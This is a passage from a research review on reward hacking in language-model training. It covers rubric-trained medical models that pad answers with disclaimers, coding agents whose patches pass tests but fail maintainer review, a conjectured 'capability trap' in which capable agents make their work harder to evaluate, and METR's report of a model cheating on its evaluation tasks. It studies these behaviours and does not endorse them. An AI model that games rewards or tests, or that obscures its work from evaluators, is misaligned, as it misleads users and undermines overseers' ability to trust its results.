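Each answer has a rent value, so rent can replace *f* in the covariance rule. The forecast then requires gold scores for the sampled answers, but nobody has to guess which features will produce the rent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also fixed these forecasts before the runs. The table lists the six edits in the main analysis, from the largest forecast rise in rent to the largest forecast fall. All changes are measured relative to the placebo, in standard deviations.

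| Price of headers | Price of list markers | Price of summaries | Forecast (before scaling by κ) | Change in rent, steps 20–30 | Change in rent, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Up | +0.009 | +0.023 | +0.070 |
| Up | Down | Down | +0.008 | +0.024 | +0.100 |
| Up | Up | Up | +0.005 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Up | Up | Down | +0.001 | −0.006 | +0.160 |
| Down | Down | Down | 0.000 | −0.008 | +0.106 |
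| Down | Up | Down | −0.009 | −0.029 | +0.232 |

(Some edits also raised the price of resource lists.)

The forecast ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. The edit in the last row looked best before training and during its first steps but ended with the most rent. Almost all the late change came from the gold reward, so the answers had become worse than those from the placebo run.

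A short trial run would have misled the developers in the same way, because the observed ranking reversed between steps 25 and 200. The forecast was right in the early period, but the edits had little effect then. None changed rent by more than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with up to 0.23 in the late period.

Six edits are few, but the reversal happened again in two more batches of runs from three of the starting policies. In one, the researchers gave every altered reward model the same initial spread of rewards, in case larger spreads had made some policies learn faster, and the correlation went from 1.00 to −0.60. In the other, which used GRPO, it went from 0.89 to −0.83.

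The real upgrades did not reverse. All three were forecast to reduce rent and raise the gold reward, with the largest changes from the model trained on 80,000 pairs and the smallest from the one in the other family. The forecast was correct in both periods, and the signs were also right when the researchers added the other three starting policies. So the rule was reliable for replacements trained on more data, but not for edits that targeted particular features, which are probably what a developer would try first after finding a gap.

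### Distance travelled

The edits with the most late rent generally moved the policy furthest. The researchers measured how much further each policy moved than under the placebo, in KL divergence. The rank correlation between this extra movement and late rent was 0.89 in the first batch and 0.77 in the equal-spread batch. They found this link in exploratory analyses, after seeing the results. For the GRPO runs, they predicted a positive correlation in advance and again found 0.77.

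Policies changed most after the reward for headers was cut. The number of headers at first fell about as much as the rule predicted, but by the end of training it had fallen by two to three times the predicted amount, possibly because the covariance changes as the policy does, making a forecast from the starting policy less accurate.

They tested this more directly with a price rise and a price cut of equal size. They predicted that the policy would move further after the cut, and it did in all nine comparisons. They also predicted that the gold reward would fall further after the cut and in step with the distance moved, but the results did not support this. Distance therefore looks like a warning sign, but it has not been shown to cause the fall in gold reward.

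In another exploratory analysis, they recalculated the covariance after 400 steps. After the price cut, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at one setting of the KL penalty, and at another it had become an incentive to add formatting. They don't know why the sign changed.

The initial samples also gave no reliable way to predict how far a policy would move during training. The variation in reward change among answers to the same prompt had a rank correlation of 0.94 with that distance in the first batch, but −0.09 in the equal-spread batch. For now, developers can only recalculate the covariance during training.

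### Thirteen earlier patches

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also applied the rule to 13 *patches* (attempts to reduce rent) from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. Seven replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward on all answers or a random subset, usually with a penalty for high rent. Four penalised length. One used the lower of two reward models' scores, and the last checked only answers on which two reward models disagreed strongly.

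The calculated effects ranked the 13 patches in nearly the same order as their actual changes in rent, with correlations of 0.91 after 50 steps, 0.97 after 100 and 0.99 after 150. The researchers already knew the outcomes when they designed the calculation, so this wasn't a true forecast, although the calculation had no parameters to adjust.

The ranking was also easier than it looks, because a rule that penalises rent will tend to reduce it, and larger or more frequent penalties will tend to reduce it more. After the researchers removed the average difference between types of patch, the correlations fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. For the gold reward they were only 0.28 to 0.51, so the calculation predicted reductions in the gap between the two rewards much better than it predicted improvements in the answers. The comparison also ends at step 150, before the period in which the forecasts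 for the altered reward models had reversed.

### Qualities that nobody counted

All of the supply forecasts concern features that a program can count, and most of the edits targeted those features directly. None of the runs tested what happens to a quality such as candour when the reward omits it and only a careful reader can judge it.

In principle, the rule covers that case. Doctors could rate the candour of sampled answers, and the medical company could calculate the covariance between their ratings and the reward. If the model has not yet been trained on the evaluation, Δ*r* is the whole reward, because the alternative is no training. A negative covariance would support the claim that candour will fall at first, which the gap in the evaluation does not support on its own.

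The ratings would need to be numerous and accurate. If candour and the reward have a within-prompt correlation of −0.05, it takes about 1,500 ratings to distinguish this from zero. Such a weak correlation could still matter, because with κ at 45 (roughly the value in the experiment) and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the reward change, the forecast is that candour falls by 0.45 standard deviations. If the doctors mistake stock cautions for candour, they will forecast the wrong quality.

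The late rise in rent suggests another difficulty, because most of the damage was in something that nobody had counted. The researchers estimated that the changes in formatting, summaries, resource lists and length should have lowered rent by 0.011 standard deviations on average, but it rose by 0.118.

### Previewing the trained model

Reading the answers a policy would give after training might make it easier to notice a quality the evaluation misses. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) approximates the trained policy without doing the training, by combining policies already trained on other rewards.

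PoEM, short for Product of Experts Mixing, starts from the same equilibrium formula as the covariance rule. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, with weights α, the best policy for it is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha_k}$$

where π*ₖ* is the policy trained on old reward *k*. To find the weights for an unfamiliar reward, the method scores a small set of answers with it, then fits those scores to how much more or less probable each old policy makes the answers than the reference policy does. The combined policy can then write answers one token at a time.

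On mathematics tasks, Hamidieh and colleagues previewed the results of training on three mixtures of a reward for correctness and a reward for length. The previews were within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policies' accuracy and 15 tokens of their average length. The best single old policy could be off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

The effects of training on entirely new rewards were harder to forecast. PoEM flags likely failures with a *coverage score*, which is the share of variation in the new reward that the old policies can account for on fresh answers. "Coverage" here describes the set of old policies, not an evaluation. A prediction counted as a failure if the preview recovered less than half of the gain in reward and was no closer to the trained policy than the untrained model was. 3 of the 23 predictions with good scores failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor scores.

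Most of these experiments used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A preview can also match the reward without matching the behaviour, as often happened with policies trained on fixed sets of answers rather than on their own answers. That would be a serious fault for a company looking for unrewarded changes, because the preview could show the right score but the wrong side effects. Hamidieh and colleagues consider a preview most useful for effects that the reward doesn't measure, but they have not tested whether PoEM predicts them.

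Like the searches for unlisted dimensions, both methods can miss behaviour that is rare before training. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that the new reward model scores very highly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took 3,200 answers from each starting policy, and a sample of that size has about a 73% chance of not including the trick. Neither the covariance nor the coverage score would then reflect it. But each of their 200-step runs generated 102,400 answers, enough for the trick to appear about ten times even if training did not make it more common.

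## What fell when rubrics left qualities out

Mahmoud and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI trained a model against medical rubrics that mostly rewarded answers for what they included. Relevance and factual correctness, which a program can't simply count, both fell. Anyone could have read the rubrics before training began, so we can ask which of these losses an auditor would have predicted.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the policy. They used either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. The verifier was either GPT-4o-mini, which they call weak, or GPT-OSS-120B, which they call strong. The two sets of prompts and two verifiers made four main runs with otherwise identical settings. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3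 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

### Credit that the answer had not earned

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria the verifier had credited since the previous check were rejected by all three panel members. If the verifier newly credited ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejected four, the share would be 40%. They had also tested both verifiers beforehand on answers from the untrained model.

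| Run | Wrong credits before training, as a share of all verdicts | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 4.8% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong verifier | 5.5% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The four runs rank in the same order by error rate before training as during it. This is unsurprising because the two columns measure closely related things, but it means that a quick test of the verifier before training would have identified the runs most at risk.

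Some of the rise under the weak verifier could be due to chance. Once a policy stops improving, most newly credited criteria will be ones where the verifier happened to change its verdict, and many of those verdicts will be wrong. But chance alone wouldn't explain why the weak verifier's reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise in medicine.

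The mistakes were also of predictable kinds. A language model described the cause of each of 53,447 wrongly given credits. In 36%, the verifier credited an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer implied but never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or topic instead of the one required. This mix barely changed during training or between verifiers, although the weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes.

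Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested for such mistakes. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met that criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Some deletions may have been incomplete. An auditor could run the same test before training and check a sample of the deletions by hand. Graders giving credit for missing content may also partly explain why removing the key recommendation hardly lowered the medical reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

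Mahmoud and colleagues checked their medical runs on HealthBench, whose rubrics they had not used in training. Under the weak verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (they report a quarter). Under the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. On this measure, training past step 200 under the weak verifier brought no benefit, but both policies still finished well above their starting point.

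### Better by the rubric, worse without it

A strong verifier did not fix the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the final medical policy from the strong-verifier run on 500 prompts. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. Both sets of judges were the same three models. The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

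| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

To explain this, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria for these prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight. Just over half of that was for stating particular facts, and the rest was for lists of items, style, safety disclaimers and mentions of a topic. Criteria about avoiding faults, such as errors or invented details, had 8.6%.

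During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first group to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The oddest result was that the safety rating fell slightly even though answers included 60.4% of safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%, the largest gain of any category. The rubrics covered safety, but they measured it by disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer without making its advice safer.

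HealthBench's rubrics are less lopsided, with 76.1% of their weight on things to include and 22.5% on faults to avoid. The trained model's official HealthBench score rose by nearly half, but on HealthBench prompts, judges without a rubric again found the model more complete (+0.84), less concise (−1.38), less accurate (−0.42) and slightly worse overall (−0.24). Another rubric-based benchmark can therefore be used to detect a bad verifier and still miss much of what the training rubrics left out.

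The losses were probably smaller on HealthBench because the trained model gave shorter answers to its prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller losses consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't explain the ratings, because neither the training nor these judges used them.

### What an auditor could have predicted

An auditor who had sorted the criteria before training would probably have predicted that completeness would rise and that conciseness and relevance would fall. Factual correctness is harder to predict, because about half the weight was for stating specific facts, which ought to encourage accuracy, but only 3.6% was for checking that an answer contained no errors. An auditor who trusted the disclaimers would have predicted that safety would rise.

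The broad pattern matches what someone auditing the rubrics would have predicted, but Mahmoud and colleagues analysed the weights after seeing the results. Someone who expected longer answers could also have guessed, without reading any rubrics, that the answers would become more complete, less concise and less relevant.

Even the fall in factual correctness may partly reflect length. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for including things tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The judges' scale counted errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so a long answer could get a lower rating than a short one with the same error rate. The instructions also told judges to mark down long lists that contained several errors. A patient may well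 be worse off with more false statements, even if the model is no less reliable per claim.

The judges are a further weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel's verdicts on individual criteria agreed reasonably well with those of medical and science experts, but this doesn't validate the panel's ratings of whole answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that the choice of judge can change the result. When two models compared trained and untrained policies without a rubric, both preferred the untrained policy in medicine. In science, one preferred the untrained policy in 1.2% of the pairs with a clear winner, and the other in 90.3%.

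Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs. But the medical reversal seems robust, since *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found it in all three runs at each of two model sizes.

To make a forecast in advance, researchers would have had to name each quality, state whether it would end above or below the original model's level, and specify who would measure it and how. They would also have had to state what result would count against the forecast. One option is to train a second policy on rubrics that give more weight to avoiding faults, and predict that relevance and factual correctness would fall less even among answers of the same length. That prediction does not follow from the simple length forecast.

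Forecasting the size of the losses would have required the verifier's error rate as well as the rubrics. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak verifier and 0.95 under the strong one, although the rubrics were the same. (These figures come from a separate comparison of all four runs.)

### Changing how criteria combine

If missing or underweighted criteria cause the losses, correcting them should bring the neglected quality back. Several experiments from 2026 change a rubric's criteria or weights, but none of those below predicts which quality will recover and then tests that prediction. The closest to a controlled comparison is in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where the researchers trained the same model on medical prompts with several versions of the reward:

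| Training reward | Appropriateness | Score on HealthBench's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| More weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Maximum answer length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

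Grouping criteria changes how much each one is worth. Suppose a rubric gives 1 point each for an emergency referral, a temperature check and advice to drink fluids. If the points are simply added up, including the advice about fluids always earns 1 point. If the three are instead grouped, so that an answer earns 3 points for meeting all of them and nothing otherwise, the advice earns nothing without the referral. With a 5% chance of a correct referral and a 50% chance of the temperature check, the advice is worth 3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.075 points on average. But the referral is worth all 3 points when the answer already meets the other two criteria.

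Grouping the original criteria, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The researchers therefore dispute Mahmoud and colleagues' emphasis on what rubrics leave out, and attribute the loss to the weighted sum instead. Their results are consistent with both explanations, because every trained model in the table was still far less appropriate than the untrained one.

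Reweighting the criteria is the simplest repair, but it did not improve appropriateness. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, and penalised needless tests. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, this would have raised the critical ones from 13.5% of the positive weight to about 38%. A likely reason for the failure is that, whatever a critical criterion's weight, the verifier still counts it as met when the relevant sentence is buried in a very long answer.

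The *failure clauses* in the last row cancel a group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care. They are the closest thing in the experiment to the missing penalties. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a small difference given that results varied by one to three points between runs. The removal was also incomplete, because it deleted only sentences with explicit wording about failure.

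### Balancing the dimensions

Xia and colleagues measured conciseness during training. Their chat rubrics included criteria for it, but answers met fewer of these criteria as the total score rose, probably because other dimensions had much more weight.

They first tried giving each dimension equal weight. This lowered the average score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general chat prompts, from 67.4 to 64.8 over the last third of training. They attribute this to the dimensions whose scores varied most between answers, which still dominated the reward. They then expressed each dimension's score in standard deviations, relative to the other answers to the same prompt, before averaging. This raised the benchmark score to 72.5 and preserved conciseness better. At the end of training, the average answer was 4,496 characters instead of 5,180.

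The repair slowed the loss of conciseness but did not stop it, since answers were still getting longer. Benchmark scores rose more in chat and science, where the rubrics were unbalanced, than in medicine, where they were most balanced, which fits the idea that uneven weights cause neglect. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, using rubrics from the same collection, found by far the largest fall in appropriateness in medicine. An auditor who looked only for uneven weights would have expected medicine to be comparatively safe.

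Adjusting weights automatically can also backfire. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria that some answers to a prompt meet and others don't. Late in training, the medical policy averaged 27.0% with POW3R and 28.2% with the ordinary rubric, as scored by a stronger judge. They suspect that POW3R favours the criteria that the policy is learning to game. Their own method ignores a random selection of criteria at each step, so the policy can't rely on any criterion always counting. Ignoring about half of the criteria raised the score to 30.1%.

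At the end of training, the policy trained with the random method met 44.0% of the criteria on awareness of the user's context, compared with 31.3% for the ordinary rubric. The random method barely changed communication, and in a smaller model it barely changed context awareness either. Each figure comes from a single run, and Yang and colleagues did not choose the method to protect any particular quality.

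### Adding what the rubric lacks

Xia and colleagues also tried to supply missing dimensions without naming them. They took the score of a reward model trained on human preferences, removed the part that the rubric's dimensions could explain, and added the remainder to the reward as a further dimension. The average Arena-Hard score was 79.6, compared with 67.4 for training on the rubric alone and 77.1 for training on the reward model alone, so most of the improvement came from using a better reward. The method doesn't show which qualities the remainder contains, and it brings in the reward model's biases.

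Fan and Yoon's reward includes ratings for the missing qualities of relevance, coherence and concision. The lowest of the three ratings can cut the rubric part of the reward by up to half, so an answer that meets every criterion but is full of padding loses much of its reward. These ratings target two of the qualities that fell most in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

Combined with other changes, including stricter checks on evidence, the method raised scores on a difficult version of HealthBench by 2.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary rubric training. We can't tell from these scores whether the answers became more concise or more relevant. To find out, Fan and Yoon could train one policy with the three ratings and one without, then ask doctors to compare the answers without seeing the rubric or the ratings.

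## Agents with tools, and agents that affect their evaluator

Fan and Yoon could rate the qualities missing from their rubrics because a written answer has a limited number of qualities. Wang and Huang argue that evaluators can no longer do this once a language model becomes an *agent*, which works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

### How tools could outrun an evaluation

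The argument adds an axiom about tools to the four behind the theorem on neglect. Each tool brings at least one new quality dimension, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact brings at least one more. Suppose the medical assistant can open a patient's record and search a database of drug interactions. It might use both correctly and still go wrong between them, by looking up only one of the patient's two prescriptions. With *T* tools, the number of dimensions is then

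$$N(T)\;\ge\;T+\alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

where α is the share of pairs whose interaction matters.

Wang and Huang also assume that each dimension takes at least some fixed amount of effort to evaluate. Connecting a new tool takes roughly the same effort however many tools the agent already has, but evaluating it in combination with every existing tool takes more effort the more tools there are. A complete evaluation therefore needs a budget that grows with the square of *T*. Their Proposition 2 is that if the budget grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions the evaluation covers tends to zero.

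Suppose half of all pairs of tools interact (α = 0.5) and the developers evaluate three dimensions per tool. The share they cover is then at most 12/(*T* + 3), so they can cover every dimension only if there are nine tools or fewer. With 20 tools, they evaluate 60 of at least 115 dimensions, or at most 52%. With 50 tools, they evaluate 150 of at least 663, or at most 23%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on α staying the same as the agent gains tools. Wang and Huang give reasons only for α being above zero. If each tool interacts with just four others, there are two interacting pairs per tool and 3*T* dimensions in total, so three evaluations per tool cover them all, however many tools there are.

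### Whether lower coverage means worse work

Wang and Huang also claim that the distortion of the agent's behaviour keeps growing as coverage falls. They say this follows from Proposition 1, but that result shows only that some distortion exists.

We can check the claim in their own model. As in the earlier worked example, let λ be 0.8 and let quality be the square root of effort. Also suppose that the score gives every evaluated dimension its true weight. The last two columns show how much of the best attainable quality the agent loses:

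| Tools | Dimensions evaluated | Loss if all dimensions matter equally | Loss if each unevaluated dimension matters a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 23% | 25% | 1% |
| 100 | 12% | 25% | 2% |
| 500 | 2% | 13% | 10% |

An agent with 50 tools and mostly trivial gaps in its evaluation loses far less than an agent with 20 tools and important gaps, even though the evaluation covers less than half as large a share of the first agent's dimensions. So the number of unevaluated dimensions is a poor predictor of the damage unless we know roughly how much they matter. For the medical assistant, the link between the patient's record and the drug database could matter more than every interaction involving its calendar.

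When all dimensions matter equally, the percentage lost eventually falls as the number of tools grows, although the absolute loss keeps rising towards a ceiling. With 500 tools, the score covers so few dimensions that diminishing returns limit how much effort the agent puts into them, and it divides the rest of its effort as its developers would want. But if the agent cared only about its score, the loss with 500 tools would be 85%.

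A check on the final outcome can also respond to many interactions at once. A doctor who reviews the assistant's finished advice may notice a missed drug interaction whichever tools were involved. Such a check gives only one score, but that can be enough, as Wahi also points out. The greater weakness of outcome checks is that they miss anything that leaves no trace in the result, such as the assistant opening another patient's record.

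The *reward-lens* library includes a rough version of Proposition 2. It multiplies each under-coverage score by

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{2^T}{T+1}+1\right)$$

and caps the result at 1. The factor is about 3.3 for six tools and 15.6 for 20. In the earlier example, tone had an under-coverage score of 0.33 and candour had a score of 1. With six tools, both score 1, so an auditor can no longer tell a moderate gap from a complete one. Accuracy stays at 0 however many tools the agent has. The library's documentation calls the factor a heuristic, and it is not a good basis for a forecast.

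### One tool and weaker reasoning

Wang and Huang predict that giving the same model a larger set of tools will make its work worse on the dimensions that nobody evaluates. Researchers could test this by varying the number of tools and measuring some of those dimensions each time. No published experiment seems to have done this.

The nearest study is probably *From Proof to Program* by Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), who gave seven language models competition mathematics problems, with and without a tool for running Python code. They chose problems where code helps but can't supply the whole solution. When the final answers were correct, they compared the reasoning, which a check on the answer alone would miss.

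| Average over seven models | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Steps of the reference solution that were missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the reasoning | 52.4% | 47.6% |

The models often used code to check many cases when the problem called for a proof. The more often a model ran code, the worse its reasoning was compared with its reasoning without the tool. However, harder problems may need more runs, so the number of runs may not be the cause.

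These averages fit the idea that work shifts away from what the final answer reveals, but the differences are small and the judge was a language model. The judge preferred the reasoning with the tool for two of the seven models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which were also the two whose accuracy improved most. The experiment can't test the claim about pairs because it used only one tool. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also trained a model to use code as support for its reasoning, which improved both its reasoning and its accuracy, so having the tool doesn't necessarily make reasoning worse.

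### Code that passes its tests

Programming offers much more data on agents. Automated tests check what a program does, but not whether its code is readable, adequately documented and consistent with its project's conventions. An auditor could list these gaps before any agent wrote any code.

In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares test results with human review of the same code. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the tests, which it could not see, in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its *patches* (proposed code changes) and found none that a project could accept without further changes.

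| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed. The percentages in the last column are very rough because there were only four such patches. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers (the developers who decide which changes to accept).

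METR (2026) dealt with some of these problems in a larger study in March. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems where automated tests decide whether a patch succeeds. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent or changed standards.

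Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted approval rate was 24 points below the pass rate on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Some rejections were for style or other aspects of code quality, which the tests don't measure. Others were because the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem, so the tests were also a poor measure of whether the code worked.

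METR could have somewhat overestimated the gap. It assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, and a small check supported this for 26 of 27 problems. But OpenAI describes a problem in the benchmark where many valid solutions fail because the tests require a function with a particular name. METR also stresses that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review.

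Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a newer benchmark meant to score whether a maintainer would accept the work. Maintainers chose its tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark uses a weighted rubric, but a patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Cognition claims that its benchmark gives 81% fewer wrong verdicts than other leading benchmarks.

### Where the gap came from

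Neither METR study shows that training made code quality worse, because neither compares a model with an earlier stage of its own training. Comparing successive models helps a little. METR calculated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
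| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Progress looks much slower by the maintainers' standard, but METR considers only the difference in level robust. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality. A quality the tests ignore can therefore improve while the gap remains large.

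Early coding assistants also wrote code with flaws that tests miss. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) cites a study by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of 1,689 programs from GitHub Copilot had security weaknesses. Copilot's model had learned mainly by imitating existing code, so training against tests can't have been the main cause. Among 13 current models, Kadam found that the more capable ones wrote more secure and maintainable code, but not more efficient code. Developers may now reward some of these qualities directly, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of rewarding correctness.

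Controlled training runs give clearer evidence of neglect. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), agents started from the same model and trained for equally long with different rewards:

| Reward | Problems solved at the first attempt | Precision of the agent's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct code and a score for its tests | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Correct code and credit for useful checks within its tests | 43.0% | 41.7% |

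Rewarding the neglected skill also improved the measured one, much as the Indian teachers' bonuses also helped in subjects they didn't cover. When the researchers reduced the weight on correctness, precision rose to 43.2% but the share of problems solved fell to 38.9%. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for speed. Training on correctness alone produced slower programs than training that also took running time into account, and some of the alternatives improved correctness just as much. Both comparisons show that training on the usual reward missed possible improvements, but they don't show that it made the model worse than it was before training.

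Kadam comes closer to showing actual damage, by selecting among a model's answers instead of training it. The selection favoured code with fewer warnings from a *static analyser*, a program that looks for likely faults without running the code. On two models, fewer of the selected programs passed hidden tests of correctness as the number of candidates grew. However, none of the techniques Kadam tried measurably changed correctness on programming contests held after the models' training data ended, so the loss may be limited to older benchmarks. Such evidence is scarce, since only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve.

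Code can also get worse without further optimisation. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents extend their own programs repeatedly. Their code became more repetitive and concentrated more of its complexity in a few places, and both problems grew faster than in a sample of projects that people maintain. Instructions to write better code improved the starting point but didn't stop the decline. To separate this decline from the effects of training, maintainers would have to review patches from the same model before and after it was trained to pass tests, without knowing which were which.

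### When the evaluation itself gets worse

In all these cases the tests stay the same, whatever the agent does. Wang and Huang call this the *Goodhart regime*. In their *Campbell regime*, the agent also makes the evaluation less effective by producing work that is harder to assess. It can do this without altering the evaluator's code. Developers in the Goodhart regime can expect better work if they improve the evaluation, but in the Campbell regime a capable agent might undo their improvements faster than they make them.

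Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent below some threshold of capability puts all its effort into the work, because the first units of effort are so productive. Once the agent passes that threshold, further work adds so little that it gains more by weakening the evaluation. They also conjecture that this could create a *capability trap*, a range of capability in which a more capable agent serves people worse.

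An invented example shows how both could happen. Suppose an agent's score is √*e* for *e* units of effort spent on useful work, plus 0.1 for each unit spent making its output harder to check. The 25th unit of work adds about 0.1 to the score and later units add less, so an agent with up to 25 units spends them all on work. An agent with 45 units spends 25 on work and 20 on obscurity. If obscurity doesn't harm the user, true quality stays at 5. If each unit of obscurity lowers true quality by 0.05, it falls to 4, and the user would be better off with the 25-unit agent.

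The example produces a threshold because it assumes that obscurity increases the agent's reward. But in the objective that Wang and Huang use for their theorems, the agent loses the reward it was getting from a dimension when that dimension loses coverage, so it would never put effort into reducing coverage. The conjecture requires an evaluator that gives credit for what it can't check, as a tired examiner might with a long and technical answer. Such an evaluator may well be realistic, but the paper does not model one.

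Wang and Huang acknowledge that they have not proved either conjecture. Their argument for a threshold requires the net benefit of manipulation to rise steadily with capability, which they have not shown in general. If the benefit can also fall, there may be several thresholds. They also assume that effective coverage never increases as agents become more capable, because more complex work is harder to assess. But a more capable agent could explain its work more clearly, and developers could use it to build better evaluations.

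They present the trap as the first economic account of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong. In their version, the agent's goals stay the same while the relative returns to honest work and manipulation change. The agent also doesn't need a plan to hide its intentions while it is weak, though such a plan is a large part of what makes Bostrom's scenario alarming.

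### A time horizon that depends on cheating

In June, METR (2026) reported a case in which an agent's behaviour made an evaluation much less informative. METR was measuring the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its own set of software tasks. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the evaluation or used a strategy that the task did not allow. The rate it detected was higher than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate then depended on how METR scored those runs:

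| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting every case of cheating as a failure could underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a model this capable. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

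The case shows that an evaluation can lose much of its value even when the evaluators notice the cheating. METR had to rely on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. The case doesn't confirm the conjectured threshold, because the post reports on only one model and METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

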